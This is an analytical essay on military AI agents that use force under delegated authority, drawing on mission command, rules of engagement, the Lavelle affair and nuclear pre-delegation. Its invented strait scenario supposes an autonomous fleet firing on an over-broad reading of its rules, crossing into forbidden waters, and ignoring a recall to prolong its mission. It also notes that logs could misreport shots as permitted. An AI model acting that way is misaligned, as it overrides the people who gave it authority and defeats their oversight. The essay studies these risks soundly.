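# Acts of military AI that are neither ordered nor rogue

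## What is an act that is neither ordered nor rogue?

Armed forces often use force that no superior specifically ordered. A government sets a goal and some limits, commanders pass them down, and whoever is on the scene decides whether they cover a particular ship or aircraft. The result is a *delegated act*, which no one specifically ordered but which rests on authority the state gave and serves a goal the state set. An AI system with this kind of authority can also perform a delegated act, in which case it is neither carrying out a specific order nor turning against its owners.

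In an invented case, State A has a patrol fleet of uncrewed vessels controlled by an AI system. A's navy has told the fleet to "keep the strait open", under standing rules that permit force against hostile intent and leave the judgement of intent to the unit on the scene. A survey ship from State B shadows a convoy for six hours. The fleet disables the ship, and A's government learns of this at about the same time as B's. No officer in A ordered the action, and nothing malfunctioned. The sensors correctly identified a survey ship, the software classed six hours of shadowing as hostile intent, and the weapon worked.

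### Where the authority comes from

The fleet's authority came in two parts. The phrase "keep the strait open" is a *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when plans fail. Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), also includes the method, calling for a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". It treats such a statement as necessary for *mission command*, the doctrine of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. The fleet's four-word phrase falls short of that standard because it gives a purpose but no method, and barely hints at an end state. It doesn't specify to whom the strait should be open or how much damage to relations with B is acceptable.

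*Rules of engagement* are directives on when, where and how a unit may use force. Standing rules apply without a new order until someone changes them. In such rules, *hostile intent* means the threat of imminent use of force, and it may permit a unit to fire first. *Pre-delegation* is a more drastic form of advance permission, in which leaders grant authority to use a weapon, usually a nuclear one, in stated emergencies.

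The fleet's software is an *AI agent*: an AI system, often built around a large language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools or other machines. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) observe in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the limits of such a system's authority often stay ambiguous when people give it a high-level goal. British doctrine had already accepted something similar in 2017, when the Ministry of Defence expected an autonomous aircraft's overall activity to be predictable, but not necessarily its individual actions (quoted in Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*). This comes close to describing a delegated act. Richard and colleagues point to a current programme, "Agent Network", which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Its agents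 are to scan intelligence and operational systems and put options before commanders, whereas the invented fleet acts on the options itself.

### Three questions

Three questions distinguish a delegated act from related kinds of act: whether the state gave authority, whether the act stayed within the words of that authority, and whether the people who gave the authority wanted the act.

An *aggressive reading* is a delegated act that stays within the wording of its authority but uses more force, or uses force sooner, than those who gave that authority wanted. The strait case is an example, assuming A's admirals would have let the survey ship keep shadowing. *Overreach* is a borderline case, in which the system crosses a stated limit while still pursuing the goal its state set. A *rogue act* serves a goal the state did not set, or rejects the state's authority altogether. A *malfunction* comes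 from a technical fault or a mistaken perception. It involves no choice about how to use authority, so one has to rule it out before the three questions are useful.

| Kind of act | Authority? | Within its words? | Wanted? | In the strait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered act | Yes, for this very act | Yes | Yes | An officer at headquarters tells the fleet to disable the survey ship, and it does. |
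| Wanted delegated act | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | The survey ship turns to ram a tanker. The fleet disables it, which is what the admirals had in mind when they wrote the rules. |
| Aggressive reading | Yes, in general terms | Yes | No | The ship shadows the convoy for six hours, and the fleet disables it. |
| Overreach | Yes, for the goal | No | Usually not | The rules forbid force in B's territorial waters. The fleet follows the ship into them and disables it there, so that it cannot come back. |
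| Rogue act | No, or the system rejects it | No | No | Headquarters recalls the fleet. The fleet ignores the recall and disables the ship to start a clash that will prolong the patrol. |
| Malfunction | Yes, but a fault produces the act | Does not arise | No | The software mistakes a crane on the ship's deck for a missile launcher, and the fleet fires. |

States delegate because of cases like the ramming, where a fleet that had to ask permission first would lose the tanker. But the sentence in the rules that covers the ramming also covers, on a loose reading, the shadowing.

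Most of these rows look alike to B because, in each, one of A's vessels has disabled one of B's ships. If B hits back, the result may be *inadvertent escalation*, meaning escalation caused by a deliberate act that the actor did not expect the rival to see as escalation.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists and lawyers have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another. The party that hands over the task is the principal, and the party that takes it on is the agent. The *principal-agent problem* is that the agent may know different things from the principal, or pursue different things, while the principal cannot watch everything the agent does. (A principal who did watch everything would gain little from delegating.)

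*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Michael Jensen and William Meckling's classic 1976 account of agency costs to AI agents. The principal spends resources on monitoring the agent, and the agent spends resources on "bonding", or reassuring the principal. The residual loss is the harm the agent's choices still do, compared with what the principal would have chosen. In the strait, monitoring would mean officers watching the fleet's feeds, bonding might mean a report from the fleet before it fires, and the residual loss is a disabled ship and a quarrel with B. Giving the fleet wider rights to act saves A the work of review but leaves more actions that can go wrong.

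Human agents usually cause this problem out of self-interest, but it is less clear that AI agents have any. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current ones arguably have no hidden agenda, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, found only limited, though growing, evidence that they pursue interests of their own. Even without self-interest, a gap between the written goal and what people actually want is enough to cause the problem. An agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern, in which people leave something they care about out of the objective and the system finds a solution that pushes that thing to an extreme. The goal "Keep the strait open", for example, leaves out peace with B. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* describes a milder version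 among people, in which military units hoard resources and inflate their requests in response to their own incentives, without anyone intending harm.

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, starts from the premise that instructions have gaps. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or how. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard American reference text, requires a human agent in that position to infer reasonably what the principal wants, and in some circumstances to go back and ask. By that standard, the fleet's failing lies less in firing than in how it used the six hours before. If the link to headquarters was open, the fleet had ample time to ask whether shadowing counted.

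A would also have trouble finding out afterwards what went wrong. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reorders priorities between levels of command. It may have received new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the two changes look identical from outside. Economists call this hidden action. The principal sees the outcome but has to guess the reasoning unless someone kept a record.

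Buchan and Tsagourias largely accept the comparison with human subordinates for autonomous cyber weapons. In their view, such a weapon counts as a subordinate because it works within an organised system of command and control that limits its independence, as the same system limits a soldier's. They concede that commanders control soldiers through personal, physical and institutional means, but weapons through technical ones. That difference matters a great deal in the strait. A young officer on a crewed patrol boat has spent years hearing what the navy does and doesn't want, most of it in no rulebook, and knows that a career may depend on it. The fleet has only its instructions, its training and whatever limits its engineers built in.

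### Healey's spectrum

Cyber policy met a version of this problem earlier, because governments so often stand somewhere behind an attack without having plainly carried it out. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that policymakers may need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?". Jason Healey proposed a spectrum of state responsibility with ten steps:

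1. State-prohibited: the government helps to stop the attack.
2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate: the government is willing to stop it but unable to.
3. State-ignored: the government knows about it and takes no official action.
4. State-encouraged: outsiders run the attack, and the government encourages them as a matter of policy.
5. State-shaped: outsiders run the attack with some support from the state.
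6. State-coordinated: the government coordinates the outsiders, for instance by suggesting operational details.
7. State-ordered: the government directs outsiders to attack on its behalf.
8. State-rogue-conducted: elements of the state's own cyber forces attack, out of its control.
9. State-executed: the government attacks with forces under its direct control.
10. State-integrated: the government attacks with its own forces and outsiders together.

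The scale is still in use; a paper on cyber operations from the European think tank interface works with steps 4 to 10.

Only the last three steps involve the state's own forces, so only they fit A's fleet directly. The ordered act in the strait is state-executed, and the rogue act is state-rogue-conducted. The delegated act falls between those two steps, since the fleet was not out of control but nobody directed this particular use of force. The way authority is passed down more closely resembles steps 4 to 6, where a government makes its wishes clear and leaves hackers or contractors to act on them. But A can hardly disown its own patrol fleet the way a government can disown those groups.

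Healey places an attack by a state's own out-of-control forces above an attack that the state ordered from outsiders, so rank at that end of his scale depends on whose forces attacked. If even a rogue unit ranks that high, a unit acting within its authority can hardly rank lower. (The law of state responsibility has its own rule for organs that exceed their authority.) But the scale concerns blame, and B could not tell from a high place on it whether A meant to disable the ship.

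### Where the categories blur

The first question is whether A gave authority at all. Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, would say that in practice it did not. He argues that when a system acts by default, anything it finishes before a human can intervene happens without authority. In his words, the commander "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He is right that no one in A judged this ship. But the admirals would not have judged the case if a crewed frigate had fired under the same standing rules either, and few would say that the frigate lacked authority. The frigate differs from the fleet because a human on board would have judged the case. That difference is serious, but it seems better to keep it separate from the question of whether the state gave permission.

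The opposite error is to treat an act as ordered when there was hardly an order. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. Suppose the fleet's software gives an officer three options, with "disable" at the top, and ten seconds to choose. If the officer clicks "disable", the act is ordered on paper, even though the software largely determined the choice.

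It can be just as unclear whether an act stays within the words. Every officer in A's navy may know not to fire on survey ships, but under the test, firing on one counts as overreach only if that limit is written down. Otherwise it counts as aggressive reading. Sequences of acts are also hard to classify because, as Oktenli points out, autonomous operations break down into small steps that each look permissible, while the harm comes from the series. The fleet might close in on the survey ship, block its way out and then treat its sharp turn as a threat, all without breaking a rule.

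The line between a malfunction and an aggressive reading is also unclear. Mistaking a crane for a launcher is an error of perception, and counting six hours of shadowing as a threat is a judgement about a rule, but many cases fall in between. For example, the software might track the ship correctly but put the chance of an attack far too high. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) holds that agents built on language models re-conceptualise the intent they receive. If so, even a full log may not show whether the fault lay in the system's perception of the ship or its interpretation of the order.

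What A wanted is the hardest of the three questions to answer. "A" is a minister, some admirals and the lawyers who drafted the rules, and they may have wanted different things or never thought about survey ships. Their later statements are poor evidence, because officials are more likely to remember wanting the act if B backs down than if B retaliates. The test therefore has to be based on what they wanted when they gave the authority, which often no one recorded.

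Some vagueness is also deliberate. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, gives two innocent reasons: the principal may expect the agent to be better placed to decide when the time comes, or may find it impossible to list every contingency in advance. A government can also have a less innocent reason, which is to benefit from an act without having to admit ordering it. If A's officials kept "hostile intent" vague in the hope that the fleet would scare survey ships away, they wanted the act, and it belongs one row higher in the table, even though the written rules would look the same if their reasons had been innocent.

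## How much freedom do human commanders give, and where does it end?

For about two centuries, armies have given subordinates goals that leave some decisions to them. The resulting doctrine deals much more with the people who make those decisions than with how the goals are worded.

### From Jena to the current manual

Mission command goes back to Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. (The U.S. Army's 2019 manual on command, *ADP 6-0*, gives the year as 1809.) Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, thought no plan held with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he issued only essential orders and left the tactical detail to others. The Prussians tried this method, *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission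 tactics"), in three wars between 1864 and 1871, and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

Under Auftragstaktik, a commander gave a subordinate a goal, resources and a time limit. The subordinate then had to do whatever the situation seemed to require, even if this broke earlier guidance. An older U.S. Army manual, *ADRP 6-0*, describes German officers and sergeants as duty-bound to act this way.

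In an American precedent from April 1864, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but leaving the method to him. Grant also asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman replied within a week, restating the aim in his own words, which let Grant check that Sherman had understood him before anyone marched.

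Mission command has been the US Army's preferred style since the 1980s, and it gained ground again after 2012. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (Jensen and Kwon, 2025) recounts that by then centralised control had failed to keep up with events in Iraq and Afghanistan. Practice lagged behind, and General Townsend, quoted by Joint Base Langley-Eustis, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The 2019 manual was partly an attempt to fix this.

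### Seven principles

The manual rests mission command on seven principles, and each of them restrains initiative as well as encouraging it.

*Competence* comes first. Commanders keep assessing how well their subordinates do the job, which helps them decide how much to delegate. *Mutual trust* depends on judgement and character as well as skill. Officers delegate more to people whose judgement they trust. Subordinates who expect their commander to support them use their initiative more readily and have less reason to hide what they did. Trust grows out of shared experience, so there are few shortcuts to it.

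*Shared understanding* covers the limits that nobody writes down. Soldiers who have gone through the same schools and exercises know roughly what an order like "secure the bridge" rules out. This knowledge fades, so commanders have to keep renewing it by talking to their subordinates.

A subordinate may use initiative only within the *commander's intent*. Commanders write the intent themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph, and deliver it face to face where they can, so that people can ask what it means. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. *Mission orders* assign results and leave the method open, with just enough coordination to stop units from interfering with each other. They should give enough direction without being so detailed that they stifle initiative. The commander still has to check on the people carrying them out.

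*Disciplined initiative* means following the plan until it no longer fits the situation. Subordinates then consider whether the benefit of acting outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and whether the act would further the higher commander's intent. If they have time, they contact their commander first. If they don't, they act and report when they can. Under the manual, subordinates who are in doubt should act, provided the act falls within the intent. The manual also quotes a 1941 predecessor, which held that inaction deserved harsher censure than an error of judgement.

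Under *risk acceptance*, commanders decide how much risk the mission is worth and stand by subordinates who make honest mistakes, particularly in training. They avoid gambles, which are decisions that risk the force without reasonable information about the outcome. They also keep some decisions for themselves and remain responsible when they delegate authority.

The bias towards action makes sense in a large land battle, where a missed opportunity may not come again. In a peacetime standoff, acting is often riskier than waiting. If A's fleet lets the survey ship keep shadowing, A loses very little. The manual allows for this by listing the rules of engagement and the degree of legal and ethical ambiguity among the factors that should determine how tightly a commander controls a unit.

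### When a unit may fire first

American standing rules begin with *unit self-defence*. Commanders have a right and a duty to defend their units, and need no superior's permission to do so. They can respond to either a *hostile act* or *hostile intent*. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the unit, including force meant to stop it from doing its job. Hostile intent is harder to identify, because the commander has to infer it from signs such as a closing course or a radar lock. An "imminent" threat need not be immediate under these rules, so a commander can act earlier, but with more room for error.

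Outside self-defence, rules are either *permissive* or *restrictive*. Permissive rules let a commander use any lawful weapon or tactic that a superior has not forbidden, including those the rules don't mention. Restrictive rules let the commander use only what a superior has specifically approved. The American standing rules are mostly permissive, but certain weapons and actions require higher approval.

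Navies often work by *command by negation*, under which a unit acts unless told to stop. In an American carrier group, the officer in charge of air defence acts without asking before each engagement and keeps the group commander informed, and the commander intervenes only to forbid something. Naval officers announce their plans with the abbreviation UNODIR, "unless otherwise directed". The arrangement suits missile attacks, which may leave no time to ask permission, but it needs a superior who is watching, understands the situation and has time to object. Oktenli complains that a system acting by default has no real authority, which is in effect an objection to command by negation at machine speed.

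Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, analysed the trade-off in how much freedom to give units in "Rules of Engagement", a 1991 article in *Security Studies*. Rules that are too weak leave units unable to protect themselves or do their job, while under rules that are too strong, a unit may use force its government did not want and start an escalation nobody chose. Guarding against one danger tends to increase the other. A crisis makes both worse, because an opponent who notices weak rules has a reason to strike first, while under strong rules each side may mistake the other's precautions for hostile intent.

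The US Navy met the dangers of both too much restraint and too little in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the rules allowed the ship to defend itself and blamed its officers for not using them. In July 1988, after the Navy had urged its captains to respond sooner to signs of hostile intent, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The effect of a rule therefore depends partly on how captains expect their superiors to interpret it.

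### The Lavelle affair

The best-documented case of a commander stretching such rules is probably General John Lavelle, who ran the American air war in Vietnam from the summer of 1971 until March 1972.

The United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968 to bring it into peace talks, but American reconnaissance aircraft kept flying over the country. When the North Vietnamese shot one down that November, the Air Force began sending fighter escorts with authority for "protective reaction". By late 1971, the escorts could respond if the enemy fired at American aircraft or activated radar against them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes*. These two triggers correspond closely to hostile act and hostile intent. The rules covered missile and anti-aircraft gun sites below the twentieth parallel. General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of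 staff, said they allowed an immediate response but no later retaliation (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle*, 2006).

In late 1971 the North Vietnamese linked the radars that guided their missiles to the search radars that tracked aircraft more generally. American cockpits carried a receiver that detected the guidance radars but not the search radars. A missile site could now take its data from the search radars and switch on its own radar only at the last moment, giving pilots almost no warning. Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, describes the loss of two aircraft to this tactic in December. Lavelle reasoned that because the search radars were always on, the whole system was "activated against" any American aircraft over the North, so his crews could strike whenever they flew there.

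Lavelle also had the strikes planned in advance, with routes and aim points, assuming the enemy would react. The other way to stay within the rules was to send aircraft in as bait and wait for someone to shoot. Lavelle said the Navy did this, but he thought it too dangerous for his crews.

Several superiors had encouraged Lavelle, at least by his own account. He said that Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, told him in Saigon to read the existing rules liberally rather than ask Washington for new ones, and promised to back him. Clodfelter dates the visit to early November 1971, while Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to 8 December. At a conference in Honolulu, a general speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that field commanders were not aggressive enough and promised that the Chiefs would not question their aiming points. But when Lavelle bombed a radar station at Moc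 Chau on 5 January 1972, the Chiefs replied that they sympathised but that the raid had not complied with the rules and he was not to do it again.

The false reports began on 23 January. A North Vietnamese fighter was on its way to the airfield at Dong Hoi, apparently to attack American bombers, and Lavelle ordered a strike on the runway. The lead pilot radioed that the strike had succeeded and the enemy had not reacted. "We cannot report 'no reaction'," Lavelle said in the control room, because he had authority to strike only when the enemy reacted. He later said he had wanted the crews to record hostile radar. His operations chief, Alton Slay, passed the remark on as an instruction to report enemy fire. The report form listed four kinds of enemy reaction (missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and fighters) but not radar.

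Two days later Lonnie Franks, an intelligence sergeant at Udorn air base in Thailand, debriefed a crew that had not been fired on. His supervisor told him to "make it look real", so Franks invented 10 to 15 rounds of anti-aircraft fire. In some later reports the staff also changed the target, listing a truck or a supply area as a missile site. Meanwhile, accurate accounts of the same missions went up through Slay to Lavelle and Abrams, the Army general who commanded US forces in Vietnam.

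Franks wrote to his senator, and the letter reached Ryan on 8 March. The Air Force's inspector general left for Saigon the next day. He found 28 unauthorised missions, made up of 147 flights, though Lavelle thought there were fewer than 20 missions. Lavelle said he had never seen the forms until the inspector showed him some, and he stopped the strikes. WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012) quotes an interview in which he accepted that the reports were false but said that four-star generals never saw them.

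Ryan recalled Lavelle on 23 March and let him choose between retirement and a lower-ranking job. The Pentagon announced that he had retired "for personal and health reasons", and that explanation stood for about a month. Abrams, Moorer (the chairman of the Joint Chiefs) and the admiral commanding the Pacific told the Senate that they knew of nothing that could have led Lavelle to read the rules as he did. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 to leave him retired with two stars instead of four.

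### What the tapes changed

Usually no one records what the people who gave the authority wanted. In this case the president had recorded himself.

*It's a bad rap for him* (Moss and Nichter, 2010) collects the relevant conversations. In March 1971 Richard Nixon was already pleased that he could call a raid "protective reaction" while bombing much else. In September he wanted Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to find "any kind of a provocation", and wondered who would prove that the North Vietnamese had not fired. On 2 February 1972 he told Laird and Moorer that he wanted protective reaction interpreted "very, very broadly". The next day he gave Ellsworth Bunker, his ambassador in Saigon, a message for Abrams: "He can hit SAM [surface-to-air missile] sites, period." Abrams was to keep quiet about it. That June, Kissinger told Nixon that Lavelle had had reason to believe they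 wanted aggressive steps. Nixon agreed, and recalled that Laird had winked when given the same message. Later that month, Nixon told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authorisation.

This looks like a tacit order, but the dates don't entirely fit. The first three strikes on the inspector's list came before the February conversations. On Clodfelter's figures, about 70 per cent of the strikes came after them, so the president's new instructions cannot have authorised the other 30 per cent or so. Moss and Nichter regard the 2 February meeting as the moment of decision, but much of what they quote from it concerns the period after the expected North Vietnamese offensive began, when Lavelle had already gone. The message to Abrams was about missile sites, but Lavelle had also bombed runways. Nixon also seems hardly to have known of the general, since in June he asked "Who is Lavelle?"

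Senators Carl Levin and John McCain raised another difficulty in 2010, when they declined to restore Lavelle's rank. He had authorised seven strikes between 17 February and 1 March 1972, while Nixon was in China. *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2023) says Nixon wanted all bombing of the North to stop during that time. Clodfelter counters that Nixon received daily reports on the trip. Laird acknowledged in a 2007 letter that he had authorised the planned strikes, but a biography published in 2008 says he opposed Abrams's request for authority to make them.

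Official verdicts have split accordingly. An Air Force records board found in 2009 and again in 2016 that Lavelle had acted within his authority. William Webster, a former FBI director, concluded in a separate review in 2015 that the strikes went beyond the settled interpretation of the published rules but had the "implicit and oral approval" of Lavelle's superiors and the president. He also held Lavelle partly responsible for the false reports. Congress followed Webster in the defence act for 2025 and restored one of Lavelle's stars. Clodfelter wants the other restored too, and maintains that Lavelle never broke the rules.

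That last claim is hard to accept, because Lavelle conceded that some of his interpretations were "probably beyond the literal intention of the rules". His reading of "activated against" was at least arguable for missile sites, and after early February the president wanted it. But the text didn't cover runways at all, so bombing them was overreach, whether or not a superior had tacitly approved it. His superiors were also inconsistent. The Joint Chiefs rebuked the Moc Chau raid of 5 January, yet on 2 February their chairman presented the Dong Hoi raid to Nixon as an example to follow.

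A tacit order is hard to tell from an aggressive reading of the rules, partly because it is meant to leave the same paperwork. Concealment would have to work differently with software, because a minister cannot hint to an autonomous patrol fleet that it should read its rules liberally. Someone has to change an instruction, a threshold or the training, and each of those changes can leave a record. But software can still have an equivalent of the form from Udorn. A log that accepts only the reasons for firing that the rules allow will record every shot as permitted.

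### Commanding machines by intent

Some officers now want to give AI agents the kind of authority that armies give subordinates. Cody Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, argues for this in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026), drawing partly on his hobby of running dozens of agents on computers in his basement. The agents hunt for underpriced AI hardware and work within his intent even when he can't be reached. He wants the Pentagon to place agents under human commanders, test them on the actual tasks of a mission, and build trust by watching how they perform when cut off from headquarters. In his proposed pilot, each unit would have ten people, with agents making up the rest, and would start with intelligence and cyber operations. The pilot would exclude physical force, so even Nichols would not yet give his agents the job of A's fleet.

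Jensen and Kwon go further in principle. They think a soldier could express intent to an autonomous swarm, including limits and preferences, as long as the algorithm shared the soldier's points of reference. The Army would have to build an inventory of these as data. The system could reply with an estimate of whether the mission was feasible, which is roughly the check Grant got from Sherman. A 2020 paper by Eric Steele, summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, suggests giving swarms mission-type orders as pre-programmed profiles or AI-enhanced algorithms. A pre-programmed profile sounds more like the opposite of Auftragstaktik, since it settles the method beforehand.

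Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, takes the opposite view in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He argues that no machine should decide to fire in close ground combat, because it computes probabilities and does not judge. He bases this on an episode in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all indicated the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The episode supports him only in part, since human judgement failed despite every advantage, and he grants that AI might have flagged the contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean. But a busy strait, where a survey ship may or may not be a threat, presents some of the same ambiguity as the streets he worries about.

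Other sceptics think the problem is the relationship between commander and subordinate. Dash Dalrymple, also summarised by Air University, argues that replacing human subordinates with AI removes people who might refuse an unethical order. Patrick McLaughlin thinks trust and experience take time to build, even with AI. Another worry is that AI will reduce the freedom of human subordinates, because senior officers who see the same live data as the front line will be tempted to take over.

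Intent and mission orders are the easiest of the seven principles to carry over to software, since people can write them down. Competence carries over less well than test scores suggest. Nichols cites results from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at hard tasks is decent evidence that a human officer can do easy ones, but a commander can't assume this of an AI agent.

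*The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) focuses on trust and argues that the seven principles suit such weapons. Curtis Michael cites a survey of the American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. They considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more willing to use them. So people can learn to rely on a machine. But the manual calls for *mutual* trust, and software has no obvious equivalent of a subordinate's trust in a commander. This may matter little for encouraging initiative, because an agent needs no reassurance before it acts. It matters more for restraint because, as Nichols acknowledges, an agent has no career to lose, and copies of the same model can make the same mistake together.

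The two sides differ most in shared understanding. Jensen and Kwon's inventory could record exercises, past decisions and preferred tactics, but it would be less likely to contain the limits that officers never thought to state because everyone around them knew them. A's navy could try to list all these limits, starting with survey ships. As the list grew, the navy's permissive rules would become more like restrictive ones, and the fleet would have to stop and ask more often.

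## What did nuclear pre-delegation allow, and what kept it in check?

Armies can leave a lot to a junior officer's judgement because they can survive most of that officer's mistakes. They could not count on surviving a mistake with nuclear weapons, yet from the mid-1950s the United States let some senior officers use them in an emergency without asking the president. President Dwight Eisenhower gave this permission and wrote parts of the rules himself. The papers stayed secret until 1998, when the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published the first of them.

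### Starting with bombers

In February 1955 a panel of scientists under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Eisenhower that nuclear warheads should become the main weapon against Soviet bombers. Anti-aircraft weapons were inaccurate, and a large blast would make up for a near miss. The panel wanted to hit the bombers as far out as possible. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), it thought the period after detection would be too short and hectic to get presidential permission, so it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

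A practice alert that June suggested the panel was right about the delays. At the time, the military had to obtain some of its weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in an emergency. The Department of Defense (1956) warned Eisenhower that the transfer could be seriously delayed even without an attack disrupting the officials' work.

Eisenhower signed an advance authorisation to use nuclear weapons for air defence on 18 April 1956. He considered advance permission to hit military targets far from civilians "a very much less serious matter" than other nuclear use. By 1961, air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

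### The 1957 authorisation and the 1959 instructions

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader text. It added defence against attack by sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It had no effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them, which took until 1959.

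The instructions applied only to an attack of a specified kind, and only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Losing contact with Washington therefore did not by itself give a commander authority to fire, and neither did a minor incident. National Security Archive (2001) describes the threshold for forces abroad as an attack on "major" American forces with the "evident intention" of making them militarily ineffective. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises a February 1957 draft that also limited the response to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

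McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in 1964. They were then essentially the same as in 1959. On the National Security Archive's account of his memorandum, they worked roughly as follows:

| Situation | What a commander could attack | Contact with the president |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | Not required |
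| A major Soviet attack on American forces abroad | The hostile forces, but not Soviet territory automatically | Every effort first, as far as the command's survival allowed |
| A Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Soviet territory, on the order of the head of Strategic Air Command | Every effort first, as far as the command's survival allowed |

Strategic Air Command ran the long-range bombers and most of the long-range missiles. Its head could use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity" and had to confirm an attack on the United States through procedures the president had approved, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. His authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.

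A more troubling passage in the Atlantic commander's version let him assume that the United States had been attacked if he established that communication was impossible. He first had to try every available means of communication to find out whether an attack had occurred, and he had to prepare those means in advance. Still, Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that an attack had taken place. The passage, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, follows a long deletion, so other safeguards may be missing. The same instructions required the commander to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

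Eisenhower worried about how the instructions were worded and who would read them. In June 1958 he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each was to certify that he had shown them to no one else. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, soon to be secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were "of one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). The meetings were meant to create the shared understanding that armies normally build over years.

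Even this text left room for aggressive readings. In September 1958, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, reviewed a draft in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The draft defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, but gave the example of a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. It also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacker was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether a Middle Eastern country might be responsible instead. The draft allowed strikes on all parts of an attacking force, including those on Soviet or Chinese territory. Lay noted that, with long-range weapons, such defence could amount to retaliation.

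The government released the final text with deletions, so it is hard to judge how many of these gaps survived. Censors also removed several whole pages from the separate orders to commanders, including most of the operating procedures. Burr reports that the Defense Department objected to full release in 2001 because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

### Admiral Felt's subordinates

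Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960 for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the Air Force. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) says he found that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed his emergency nuclear authority to his subordinates. They could use it if they lost contact with Felt, much as he could if he lost contact with Washington. Each of these communication links failed about once a day on average.

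It isn't clear that Felt broke any rule. The 1957 authorisation allowed commanders to extend the authority only as far down as the heads of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. In December 1958, Eisenhower said that he did not want it to reach even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. In his later book, excerpted in *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, Ellsberg writes that Eisenhower authorised the commanders to delegate further. If so, Felt acted within his authority, though Eisenhower's December statement suggests that he was reluctant to give it.

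Ellsberg is the main source for this episode, and he lost the nuclear papers he had copied. He also dates the original delegation to 1958, before Eisenhower had approved the instructions. The declassified rules also required an attack, so the daily outages he describes were not enough to free officers to launch. But if the Pacific orders resembled the Atlantic ones, a long enough outage could have helped persuade an officer that an attack had occurred.

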